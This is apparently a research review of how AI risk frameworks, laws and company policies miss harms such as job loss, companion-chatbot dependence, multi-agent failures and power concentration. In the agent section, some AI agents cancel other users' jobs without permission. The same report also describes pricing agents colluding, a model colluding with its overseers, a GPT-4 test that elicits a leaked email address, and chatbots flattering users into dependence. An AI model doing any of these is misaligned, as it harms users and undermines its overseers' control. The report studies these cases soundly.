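A score of 1 corresponds to naming a harm, and a score of 3 to enforcing rules against it. A score of 2 is looser than an assigned duty, because a recommendation that obliges no one to act can also receive it.

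The 609 combinations of document and subcategory scored an average of 0.64 out of 3. Franklin then merged the subcategories into their eight groups, giving 168 combinations of document and group. Of these, 58% scored 0, 30% scored 1, 10% scored 2 and 2% scored 3. Only three or four combinations got the top score, nearly all of them in the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act.

The table shows the average across all 21 documents for five of the groups, alongside two company policies. The averages for the other three groups, which concern long-term risks, information and infrastructure, are between 0.48 and 0.67.

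| Risk group | All 21 documents | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Governance and institutions | 0.85 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Security and conflict | 0.73 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Human and societal | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The EU AI Act scored 1.3 on alignment and control and 0.5 on security and conflict, so voluntary company policies cover technical risks better than the most comprehensive binding law does. The two companies' policies contain almost nothing on economic risks. Franklin argues that companies write detailed rules for risks they already test, where safety also helps them keep selling, and that no company will write binding rules about its own market power.

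The Act may score low on security partly because much of what the EU asks of developers on weapons and cyber offence is in the separate Code of Practice. A score based on the Act alone would leave that out.

Franklin published every score with the passages and reasoning behind it and invited corrections, but names no second scorer, so we don't know how often another reader would have agreed. Two companies' averages of 2.3 also look wrong, because Franklin writes that no voluntary or corporate instrument scored 3 on any subcategory, which would limit every company's average to 2.0. Perhaps Franklin counted some internal review boards as oversight bodies. The companies would still score higher than the Act on technical risks if their scores were cut to 2.0.

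Eleven of the 29 subcategories scored close to zero everywhere. Several are worded as remedies, such as "macroprudential AI regulation" (rules to protect the stability of the whole economy) and "capability atrophy safeguards" (protection against people losing skills they hand over to AI). A low score on one of these means that governments and companies have not adopted that remedy, but they could still be dealing with the harm in another way.

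*The Human Utility Factor* (2026) has the same problem. It compares 32 instruments on six features, including whether they address job losses from AI, and concludes that none sets a quantitative, enforceable threshold for social and economic stability. It then proposes its own metric. Few laws in any field would pass this test, and even a law that funded retraining for displaced workers would fail it.

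Averages across documents can also hide strong protection in one place. Suppose the EU's ban on nudifying tools scored 3 and the other 20 documents scored 0 because they didn't cover such tools. The average would be 0.14, which looks like almost no coverage, even though a company selling such a tool in the EU would face large fines.

### AI agents and the environment

An AI agent carries out tasks on its own, for example by using other software, and can cause harms that a chatbot cannot. An agent with permission to delete files might interpret an instruction too broadly and delete too many, or several agents with conflicting goals might together do something that none of their owners intended.

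In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) looked for such risks in 18 laws, standards and taxonomies by comparing each one with the risk categories of Eticas, the auditing firm they work for. They classed seven of the 18 as compliance frameworks: the EU AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention and five standards. The table shows how many frameworks have a close or exact match for at least one Eticas subcategory.

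| Eticas category | Close matches, out of 18 | Compliance frameworks among them, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 12 | 4 |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 12 | 4 |
| Security and misuse | 11 | 3 |
| Reliability | 9 | 3 |
| Agentic AI | 5 | 1 |
| Environmental impact | 4 | 0 |

AIUC-1, a standard with controls written for agents, is the only compliance framework that closely matches the agent category. The AI Act and NIST's main framework match it less closely. Galdon Clavell and colleagues attribute this to timing, because lawmakers and standards bodies take years to finish a text, while agents came into wide use in roughly eighteen months. Franklin independently found that agents did not fit any of the 29 subcategories.

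The AI Act does cover agents used for high-risk purposes, so an agent that rejects job applicants is high-risk like any other hiring tool. The gap is in harms that agents cause by acting without supervision in settings the Act does not list. For example, a personal assistant that deletes a family's photographs is probably outside both the bans and the high-risk tier.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues call their matches tentative, and two of the empty cells look doubtful. They found no match for agent risks in MIT's repository, though it has a subdomain for multi-agent risks. They also found none for environmental impact in NIST's main framework, though it includes assessing the environmental effects of AI systems. An empty cell can mean that they saw no close equivalent to their own category, even if the document covers the subject.

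None of the firm's ten categories covers jobs, wages or the concentration of economic power. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that a comparison starting from the firm's own list cannot reveal what that list lacks, so they compared it with the twelve risk areas in NIST's generative AI profile. Seven of the twelve had direct equivalents in the firm's list, four had partial ones, and intellectual property had none. But NIST's areas do not include jobs or economic power either, so this check could not have exposed the largest gap that the other studies report.

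### Where the studies agree and disagree

The MIT mapping and Franklin's scores both show that few documents deal with economic harm, even though they used different documents and methods. All three comparisons found little on agents or on interactions between several AI systems. The results are less consistent on which harms receive plenty of attention. Security, privacy and reliability are well covered in the Eticas comparison and are among the top five subdomains in MIT's map. Bias is also well covered in the Eticas comparison.

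The two mappings differ most on how well existing documents cover the risk of people losing control of AI. This is the best-covered group of risks in Franklin's mapping, but AI pursuing its own goals is not among the five most covered subdomains in the MIT mapping. The choice of documents probably explains the difference. Franklin's sample includes several company policies on the most advanced models, and much of the text in those policies is about control. Most of the AGORA documents in the MIT mapping are US federal proposals about AI in general, and few of them single out frontier or open-weight models, according to the summary of the April update.

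How well environmental harm appears to be covered depends even more on which documents are sampled. It is near the bottom of MIT's map, yet Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe it as the category on which frameworks converge most cleanly. Their table supports a narrower claim, because all four close matches come from voluntary guidance or research taxonomies.

### How the gaps compare with recorded harm

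A missing rule matters most where people are being hurt, so incident records offer a separate check. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* compares 37,401 risk statements from developers' model cards (short documents that describe a model) on Hugging Face with 967 risks from an early version of MIT's repository and 869 cases in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025. The table gives the share of each source that falls under each of five of MIT's seven domains.

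| MIT domain | Developers' statements | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The study concludes that both developers and researchers overlook malicious use. The gap is modest for researchers, at 17% against 22%, but large for developers. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of incidents. More than 80% of developers' statements concern biased or toxic output and technical failures, which together make up about half of incidents.

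Developers also say nothing about risk more often than these shares suggest. Of about 461,000 model cards, only 14% had a section on risk, and around 85% of those sections had no substantive content, usually because the developer had not filled in the standard template. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted the statements and matched human labels for 84% of a sample of 50.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* stops in January 2025, and the mix of incidents has been changing. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline* reports that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by weak or unreliable systems fell. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents. This shift helps explain why fraud makes up 27% of the incidents in MIT's tracker and 15% in the earlier study, though the two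 teams also used different models to classify the cases.

Children's incidents show most clearly that model safety is only part of the problem. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, two researchers coded each of 1,331 cases, most of them from the OECD's incident monitor, and assigned one main failure to each:

- Deployment, design or organisational failures: 779 cases (59%), such as a chatbot discussing adult topics inside an app popular with 13-year-olds.
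- Deliberate misuse and other improper use: 297 cases (22%), such as classmates making fake nude pictures.
- Failures of the model itself: 196 cases (15%), such as a school weapons detector that mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, after which police handcuffed a student.
- Privacy and data-handling failures: 59 cases (4%).

Testing the model before release would find few of the failures in the two largest groups. The study's example is a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. Each message might pass a safety check even though the relationship as a whole was dangerous. Psychological harm was the main individual harm in 409 cases, including 79 of compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. It falls within a category of human harm that averaged 0.35 in Franklin's scores, so this thinly covered area has a long record of injuries.

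Sexualisation and sexual exploitation of children were even more common, with 447 cases combined. NIST's generative AI profile names this harm and the EU's new ban covers much of it, so the problem has been more that enforceable rules arrived late than that every list omitted the harm.

The coders' agreement was acceptable for types of harm (0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement) but weaker for the failures that caused them (0.67). Researchers conventionally want more than 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, and the study treats its findings about failures as provisional.

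Some incidents would also be hard to bring under the AI Act's strictest rules. In two counts by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, more than 60% of reported incidents fall outside the Act's two top tiers. One version of its tracker put 3% of incidents under the Act's bans and 35% in the high-risk tier, while its *Incident Overview* gives 5% and 26%.

The gap between the two versions shows how uncertain the classification is. The language model had to judge a system's intended purpose from news reports, and in the German startup study even trained reviewers could not always do that from company websites. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) presented the method as a proof of concept. The 60% also includes many deepfake scams, which are already crimes, so it does not measure harms that the law permits.

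Incident records cannot show whether lawmakers were right to write little about economic harms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year, but people don't file incident reports for economic losses such as a publisher commissioning fewer drawings.

Judging risks by expert opinion instead leads to the opposite conclusion. The specialists surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe on current trends, according to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*. A forecast is weaker evidence than a recorded injury, but for slow or widely shared harms it may be the only evidence available before the damage is done.

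### What a count of documents cannot show

The MIT map counts a document as covering a harm whether or not the document ever took effect, so four failed privacy bills would add more to the map than one enforced statute. The language model classed most AGORA documents as binding law, but according to the summary of the April update, only 44% of these were enacted, while 43% were defunct and 12% were still proposals. Many of the defunct documents were probably bills that lapsed.

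A company can also have a detailed policy but weak governance to enforce it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on risk governance, looking at who makes decisions, who can challenge them, who audits them and what the board sees. The median score was 20%. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit and eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer. The scores are based on published frameworks, and a company may have controls it does not describe. But they help explain why outsiders have little reason to be confident that staff will follow a policy under pressure, even if it reaches 2.3 in Franklin's matrix.

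Rules that exist and apply can still fail because people break them. In 227 of the 1,331 children's incidents, the main failure was noncompliance with governance or regulatory requirements. In 2023, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Amazon for keeping children's voice recordings after their parents had asked it to delete them. A coverage map would still show children's privacy as covered. The count of 227 is approximate because the coders had particular trouble separating noncompliance from breaches of social expectations.

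The number of frameworks that mention a risk is a poor guide to how systems behave. Galdon Clavell and colleagues link leaks of personal information to seven frameworks. They also cite published tests of a 2023 version of GPT-4, in which researchers put an email address into the model's context and tried to get it back. The model never disclosed the address when asked directly, but it did so 51% of the time after seeing one example of a model giving such information away, and 84% of the time after three. The model predates most of the seven frameworks, so these results don't show whether the frameworks work. To find out, a regulator would have to run the same test on current systems.

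The maps can also miss existing legal protections. AGORA collects documents that directly address AI, so the age-discrimination law in the Workday case would not count as coverage of biased hiring software.

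## How a harm ends up with no one responsible for it

The Workday case shows that someone can still be responsible for a harm that AI rules miss. Whether anyone is depends on why the rules miss it and on whether older law gives anyone a duty to prevent or repair it.

### Four ways to miss a harm

Some harms consist of many small losses rather than one large event. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI shopping assistant steers its 100 million users towards slightly more expensive products, so that each pays $50 more than necessary over a year. The total loss is $5 billion, as much as the port attack cost in the earlier example. A single incident would have to cost more than 20 million people $50 each to pass the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53, but here every purchase is a separate small loss.

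The assistant would need at least 2 billion users to reach the much higher threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The users are unlikely to act for themselves, since few would notice a $50 loss and hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over it.

Other harms arise between parties who each behave acceptably. For example, the petrol stations in a town might each use an AI agent to set prices. If every agent learns that cutting its price only makes its rivals cut theirs, prices could stay high without any agreement between the owners. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classes this as collusion. An inspector who examined only one station would find its pricing tool working as intended.

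A company can also leave a harm out of one document because another supposedly deals with it. OpenAI does this with its models' effects on emotional well-being, and Anthropic does it with harms below the catastrophic level. This is sensible if the second document requires someone to act. But a usage policy governs what customers may do, and a lonely person can come to depend on a chatbot without breaking any rule.

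The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls a wider version of this the "risk fragmentation problem". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that frameworks for social harms and for catastrophes operate separately, which leaves blind spots where risks can build up unnoticed.

Finally, a harm may not fit a scheme's basis for sorting. For example, an illustrator may lose income to a program that draws book covers equally well. The program is working as intended, and drawing is neither a use on the EU's high-risk list nor a dangerous capability. A publisher that followed NIST's process would probably record the result as a saving. A list of harms would include the illustrator's lost income, but it would not oblige anyone to act on it.

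### Four harms under five schemes

The table shows how one or two schemes of each kind cover four harms, using the three levels of coverage (named, assigned and enforced). "No category" means the scheme neither sorts for the harm nor gives anyone a duty to deal with it, though its text may mention the subject in passing.

| Scheme | Emotional dependence and self-harm linked to companion chatbots | Job loss | Failures among interacting AI agents | Concentration of economic or political power |
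|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforced, but only against harmful manipulation or the exploitation of vulnerable people | No category | Assigned for high-risk uses, from December 2027 | No category |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks | Named | No category | Assigned in part | Assigned in part |
| MIT repository | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| California's SB 53 | No category | No category | Enforced, but only for catastrophes | No category |
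| NIST's framework and generative AI profile | Named | No category | Named loosely | No category |

Several entries cover less than they appear to. The EU's bans could apply to a companion chatbot, but a chatbot can foster dependence just by being pleasant and always available, which may not count as manipulation. For agents, if OpenAI finds that a model with High capability can collude with the models overseeing it, OpenAI requires the model's safeguards to withstand that collusion. This requirement does not cover a dispute between agents that belong to different customers.

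The entry on power comes from Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which mentions "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". For now, Anthropic tests whether its models can automate AI research, but not research in the other subjects the threshold mentions, such as energy and weapons.

The table leaves out the chatbot laws that some US states passed in 2025 and 2026, because each covers a single kind of product and does not sort risks. It also leaves out general law. Defenders of the existing schemes can object that AI rules need not cover everything, because product liability, consumer, labour and competition law already apply to companies that use or sell AI. This objection is strong for some of the four harms and weak for others.

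### Companion chatbots

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, alleging that the app caused the death of her 14-year-old son. She also sued Google, Google's parent company and the two founders of Character Technologies. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court records published by an app maker, the defendants argued that the app was not a product in the legal sense, so product liability did not apply, and that the constitutional right to free speech barred all the claims.

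In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to accept that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

The distinction between the app and its words matters for emotional dependence. A missing age check is easier to describe as a defect than months of affectionate messages, though the messages may have done more of the damage. A company could remove the clearest ground for a claim by adding age checks, and its chatbot would be just as absorbing for everyone who passed them.

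No court has decided the question. Character Technologies and the other defendants settled with Garcia and many other claimants, and she dropped her case for good in October 2026. According to Moen, the terms are not on the court's docket, and by 25 October no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. The settlement may have compensated the families, but it does not establish what the law requires of other companies.

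Three days before Garcia dropped her case, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a US company reorganise its debts. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports that the company also had serious revenue problems, so the lawsuits may not be the main cause of the bankruptcy. Anyone with a new claim against the company may now have to compete with its other creditors, so a victim could recover little even when general law identifies the responsible party.

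State governments have taken a different route. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, four months after Florida did. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains the main charge, which is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The states allege, among other things, that ChatGPT assisted with suicide or failed to discourage it, encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They also cite some models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent.

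A charge about safety claims depends largely on proving that the company's statements were false, which may be easier than proving that a chatbot caused a particular suicide. Such a charge also lets a state act for many people at once. If the shopping assistant's maker had promised to find the lowest prices, a state with 2 million of its users could seek to recover $100 million, although no single user would sue over $50. The eight states are following a strategy that had already won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

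Private plaintiffs still rely on other claims. Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation group, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, alleging negligence that led to the death of a 15-year-old and to mental health harms. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes an earlier suit in which a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death.

OpenAI has changed its products while facing these claims. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards and parental controls, and it also offers reminders to take a break. In response to the states, it said that no system can be perfect and that policy should apply to the whole industry. The August changes came two months after Florida sued, which suggests that the threat of liability had some effect, but private lawsuits, bad publicity and OpenAI's own research could also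 explain them.

General law gives the families of people who die or are injured someone to sue, even if they have not yet won a judgment. It offers much less to a man of 40 who talks to a companion chatbot for five hours every night and gradually stops seeing his friends. He has no diagnosed injury, he passed the age check, and the company may never have made him a false promise. Unless a court accepts that encouraging dependence is unfair or defective, nobody has a clear duty to prevent his loss or compensate him for it.

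### Agents that work together

AI agents increasingly work with other agents, which may belong to the same company or to strangers. Besides collusion, Hammond and colleagues describe two ways groups of agents fail: miscoordination, when agents with the same goal do not manage to cooperate, and conflict, when agents with different goals do not. They also warn that developers test AI systems in isolation, although these systems will soon interact.

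Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied agents that shared a goal. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. These targets conflict because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the fewest that meets the first target, costs an average of $1,080 across all 100 patients, even if no one else is treated. The experiment measured which target the agents gave up.

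The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers who each wrote part of the program. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of them, the team's programs caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

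The main cause appears to have been diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Team members were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Across all the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but the gap fell to about 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and attempted a repair.

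Having programmers review each other's work did not reliably fix the problem, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, helped more. The most reliable fix combined a safety lead with written safety requirements. This resembles the argument for sorting risks by responsible party, since a duty worked better when one person held it than when everyone shared it.

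The result has limits. On a second task, involving a program that recommends news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. All five models came from one company.

If a hospital used such a team, a patient whose sepsis it missed would know whom to sue, because one organisation chose the agents and used their program. Responsibility is much less clear when each agent works for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) uses 77 simulated scenarios to compare groups in which every user has their own agent with a single agent that serves everyone.

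In one setting, a fully booked clinic, each urgent patient had an agent that could move a routine appointment to make room but then had to rebook the displaced patient. When information about the urgent patients arrived in pieces over several calls, groups of Claude Opus 5 agents succeeded in 70% of cases, compared with 85% for a single agent handling everyone. In 80% of the cases the group missed, at least one agent had every fact about the patient's urgency by the end, but the patient had no timely appointment, so missing information usually wasn't the reason.

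In another setting, researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget. Some agents based on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without permission, an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. The runs with this interference usually produced more value for the group, so an overall score would count them as successes even though some researchers lost work to a stranger's agent.

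A researcher who lost work this way would have trouble finding someone liable. Liability often requires a failure to take reasonable care, and Hammond and colleagues point out that the developer and the user may have neither intended the harm nor had reason to expect it. The other agent's owner had only asked it to finish some jobs. If several agents contributed, a court would also have to divide responsibility among their owners or developers.

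Joint and several liability already addresses that second problem by letting a victim recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties. But it helps only after a court has decided that somebody is responsible. Experiments like these may make that decision easier, because once researchers have published evidence that certain agents cancel other people's work, the developers of those agents will find it harder to argue that they could not have expected it.

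Whoever runs the shared calendar, budget or marketplace may be best placed to prevent such failures. In one of the simulations, the platform helped by making agents read each other's messages before committing to an order or booking. In the clinic, Opus 5's success rate across all scenarios rose from about 70% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%, with instructions to find urgent patients a same-day appointment, act on all available information and book before ending the call. Stock exchanges offer a precedent, since some halt trading automatically when prices move too sharply. None of the schemes in the table gives platforms a comparable duty towards AI agents.

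### Slow harm to a whole society

Job loss and the concentration of power involve no obvious accident to investigate. Both can build up over years, and some researchers think such gradual changes could end in a catastrophe as serious as the sudden ones on companies' risk lists.

Kasirzadeh contrasts two routes to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. In the "decisive" route, one extremely capable AI system causes the catastrophe abruptly. In the "accumulative" route, many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock that it might otherwise have survived brings it down.

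Kasirzadeh illustrates the second route with a fictional world in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, household devices are full of security holes, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets collapse, and people who no longer trust official information cannot agree on a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The society fails because of the damage it had already suffered, with the attack as the trigger.

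A regulator who judged each of those earlier harms separately could reasonably have placed every one below the threshold for catastrophic risk. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. The network would operate alongside central control of the most advanced AI.

One objection is that nobody could track so many interactions. Kasirzadeh replies that a complicated model is more realistic than a simple one, and calls for simulations and early warning signals. This reply is more a research plan than an answer, because a regulator would still need to know which signals matter and who must act on them.

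Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Workers receive around 60% of US national income and spend it on what they want. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and obey the law. If AI could do this work more cheaply, they argue, companies and states would have less reason to look after the people they no longer needed.

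The change could reinforce itself. A company that kept its human staff would lose business to one that replaced them. Companies enriched by AI could then lobby for weaker rules, and a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits could more easily ignore voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by natural resources, which have less need to answer to their citizens. At worst, people could lose the ability to secure even basic necessities. All of this could happen while each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

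Under this account, tests of individual models would find nothing wrong. Chin makes a similar point about what he calls gradual loss of control, which has no single agent or defining event. He concludes that much of the work of managing it would have to happen downstream, by controlling how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that both scenarios include feedback that makes the risks worse but none that holds them back. Societies notice and argue about what is happening to them, and they sometimes organise against a new technology. People also act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička concludes that fear of advanced AI could cause major conflict before the technology itself does,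 so a slow, unopposed slide is unlikely.

The lawsuits over chatbots support part of this criticism, since parents and state governments did push back once they saw children being hurt. But Jedlička overstates how one-sided the scenarios are. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and discusses the point at which corrective feedback can no longer contain a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice and stop the process, and answer that the companies and governments that would have to resist face the same pressures. It is also easier to organise against a chatbot that harmed a named child than against a slow fall in workers' share of income.

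Both scenarios remain arguments about a possible future. Kulveit and colleagues note that the share of US income paid for labour stayed remarkably stable for over a century. They suggest tracking that share, AI's share of the economy, and the proportion of company decisions that AI systems make. Those measurements would give their theory a fair test and let a government see when to act, but only if someone had the duty to collect them.

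### Jobs and power under general law

Labour law can hold an employer responsible for job loss in some cases. For example, an employer who used new software as a reason to dismiss mainly older staff could face the same kind of age-discrimination claim as in the Workday case. But most duties under labour law come from employing people. Kulveit and colleagues list minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax as costs that attach to human workers and have few equivalents for AI. A company that replaces its workers with AI therefore has fewer legal duties, which gives it another reason to replace them.

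Freelancers have even less protection. A publisher that stops commissioning drawings doesn't dismiss anyone, so an illustrator may run out of work without ever receiving a notice.

A state can take responsibility for repairing a loss without blaming anyone for it. Unemployment insurance does this in part for dismissed workers, although the payments usually replace only some of a wage for a limited time. Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on the income from AI, which could fund much larger payments. They also warn that if citizens came to depend on the state for their income, while the state no longer depended on their taxes, they would have less power to hold it to account. The remedy for job loss could then worsen the concentration of political power.

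Competition law lets authorities act against companies that fix prices or unfairly shut out rivals. The petrol stations are a harder case, because the owners never agreed on a price and the agents may never have exchanged a message. A regulator could instead change the market's rules to make collusion less profitable. Hammond and colleagues cite research suggesting that smaller minimum price steps on financial markets could have this effect.

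Competition law also does little about a company that becomes dominant simply because its AI is better than anyone else's, and it does not govern the state. If a government replaced its officials and soldiers with AI systems, the main legal checks would be the constitution, the courts and elections. Kulveit and colleagues fear that these could remain in law but lose their force, because a government that no longer needed people's cooperation would have less reason to worry about their refusal.

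Of the documents in the table, Anthropic's scaling policy comes closest to addressing this risk inside a company. For models that can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends controls strong enough to stop any insider, including the chief executive, from misusing the models to cause a catastrophe. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, not a commitment by Anthropic, and it would apply only once a model crossed that threshold. A company could gain a great deal of economic and political power before then by selling ordinary products.

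## Would a longer or shared list close the gaps?

Nobody is answerable for the loss suffered by the man who spends five hours a night with a companion chatbot, partly because no rule has a category that fits it. Reformers have proposed three ways to change this. Some researchers and officials want governments and companies to use one vocabulary for AI risks. Critics of company thresholds, and researchers who study harm to children, want longer or more detailed lists. Kasirzadeh's proposed network of sector bodies suggests a third approach, in which several overlapping schemes run side by side and someone is responsible for whatever none of them covers.

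### One shared vocabulary

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 measures against AI risk from 13 documents and found that the same term often meant different things. "Red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, involved different people and actions depending on the document. A regulator who required it from two companies might therefore receive results that nobody could compare. A 2022 joint roadmap by American and European officials also called shared terms "essential" for managing risk across borders.

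The MIT team responded with a taxonomy of measures. It has 23 subcategories in four groups:

- governance and oversight, such as protection for whistleblowers
- technical and security measures, such as protecting a model against theft
- operational processes, such as releasing a system in stages
- transparency and accountability, such as reporting incidents

The team placed 815 of the 831 measures (98%) in this taxonomy. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had revised the categories until measures from the same documents fitted, and because two documents, NIST's generative AI profile and a British government paper, supplied 373 of the measures.

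The researchers tried grouping the measures by the risk each one addresses, but more measures fitted a structure based on the stages of an AI system's life and on whether a measure acts on the technology or on people. A government can therefore use the taxonomy to see what kinds of measure exist, but not which harms no measure addresses. Seven of the 13 documents explicitly link their measures to risks, so someone could use the database to build a list of measures sorted by risk.

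A vocabulary can also help software sort systems. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* describes two ontologies, which define terms and the relations between them in a form computers can read. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) has 56 general concepts. Some cover a system's use, such as its purpose and the people it affects, and others cover its risks, such as their source, impact and possible controls. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 more specific terms.

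The paper's invented example is Proctify, a program that watches students through a webcam during online exams. According to its record, a university uses it to detect cheating, it may be less accurate for students with darker skin, and the provider tests for bias. Software can use five facts in the record (sector, purpose, capability, user and person affected) to work out whether the system matches a use in Annex III of the AI Act.

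Besides Proctify, the designers tried the vocabulary on two real systems. One was Uber's facial-recognition check on its drivers, which failed to recognise some people from ethnic minorities and led to unfair dismissals. The other was VioGén, which Spanish police use to predict whether a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. The designers deliberately chose systems that were very likely to be high-risk, and they chose real ones that had detailed documentation. The examples show that the vocabulary can describe cases the law already covers, but they do not test it on a harm the law leaves out.

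The ontologies also sort AI systems on the same basis as the Act. VAIR has terms for 118 purposes but only five kinds of impact, and the project covers AI systems but not general-purpose models. Other researchers have still found the work useful. Of the 63 studies citing AIRO that the designers reviewed, 22 reused it, and research groups at IBM and Nokia have drawn on the project.

Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025) go further in *The Unified Control Framework* by connecting risks to specific actions. All three work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Their framework has 15 types of risk, divided into 50 scenarios, and 42 controls, which are actions that a company can take and an auditor can check. One control can serve several purposes. For example, documenting an AI system properly helps a company meet requirements in the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, and also reduces the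 risk that users will rely on the system unsafely.

The team tested the framework on Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which the state has since replaced. The first 41 controls covered 13 of the 14 requirements the team took from the act. The exception was a company's duty to disclose discrimination it discovers in a high-risk system. The framework had controls for privacy and content-policy breaches but none for incidents in general, so the team added a 42nd.

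In this test, comparing two documents exposed an item that the law included and the company's framework lacked. Such a comparison would not reveal a harm that no law covers. The list of risk scenarios might, since it includes inequality and worse jobs, but each company decides which scenarios concern it. Eisenberg and colleagues checked the framework mostly through interviews with people at an AI governance company. They acknowledge that they did not measure how much the controls reduce risk, and that nobody had independently checked whether following them satisfies the law.

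A shared vocabulary would therefore make duties easier to compare and cheaper to meet, but it would not create a duty toward the man with the chatbot. Two regulators can agree on how to define emotional dependence even if neither has the power to act on it.

### Longer lists

The companies' main argument against longer lists is that staff time is limited, so each new item takes attention from the worst risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company wants to keep the policy "focused on our most central measures" and will meet wider legal obligations through separate documents.

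Anthropic's history gives this argument some support. The company used to require a full assessment of its models every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. A policy that required testing twice as many capabilities could also make the tests less thorough.

The counter-argument is that people can mistake an omission from a narrow list for safety. Suppose a school is choosing a homework chatbot and reads that the underlying model is below every threshold in its developer's safety policy. A teacher could easily take this as a general assurance, although the thresholds concern weapons, hacking and automated research, and do not cover whether lonely pupils will become dependent on the chatbot. Anthropic says plainly that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers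 important, but a school may see only the threshold result.

A longer list can mislead readers. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework names harmful manipulation but has no risk tiers for it, so a reader who checks only the headings may think OpenAI treats it like the other three risks. Franklin's scores already include many bare mentions like this, and longer lists could add more without protecting anyone.

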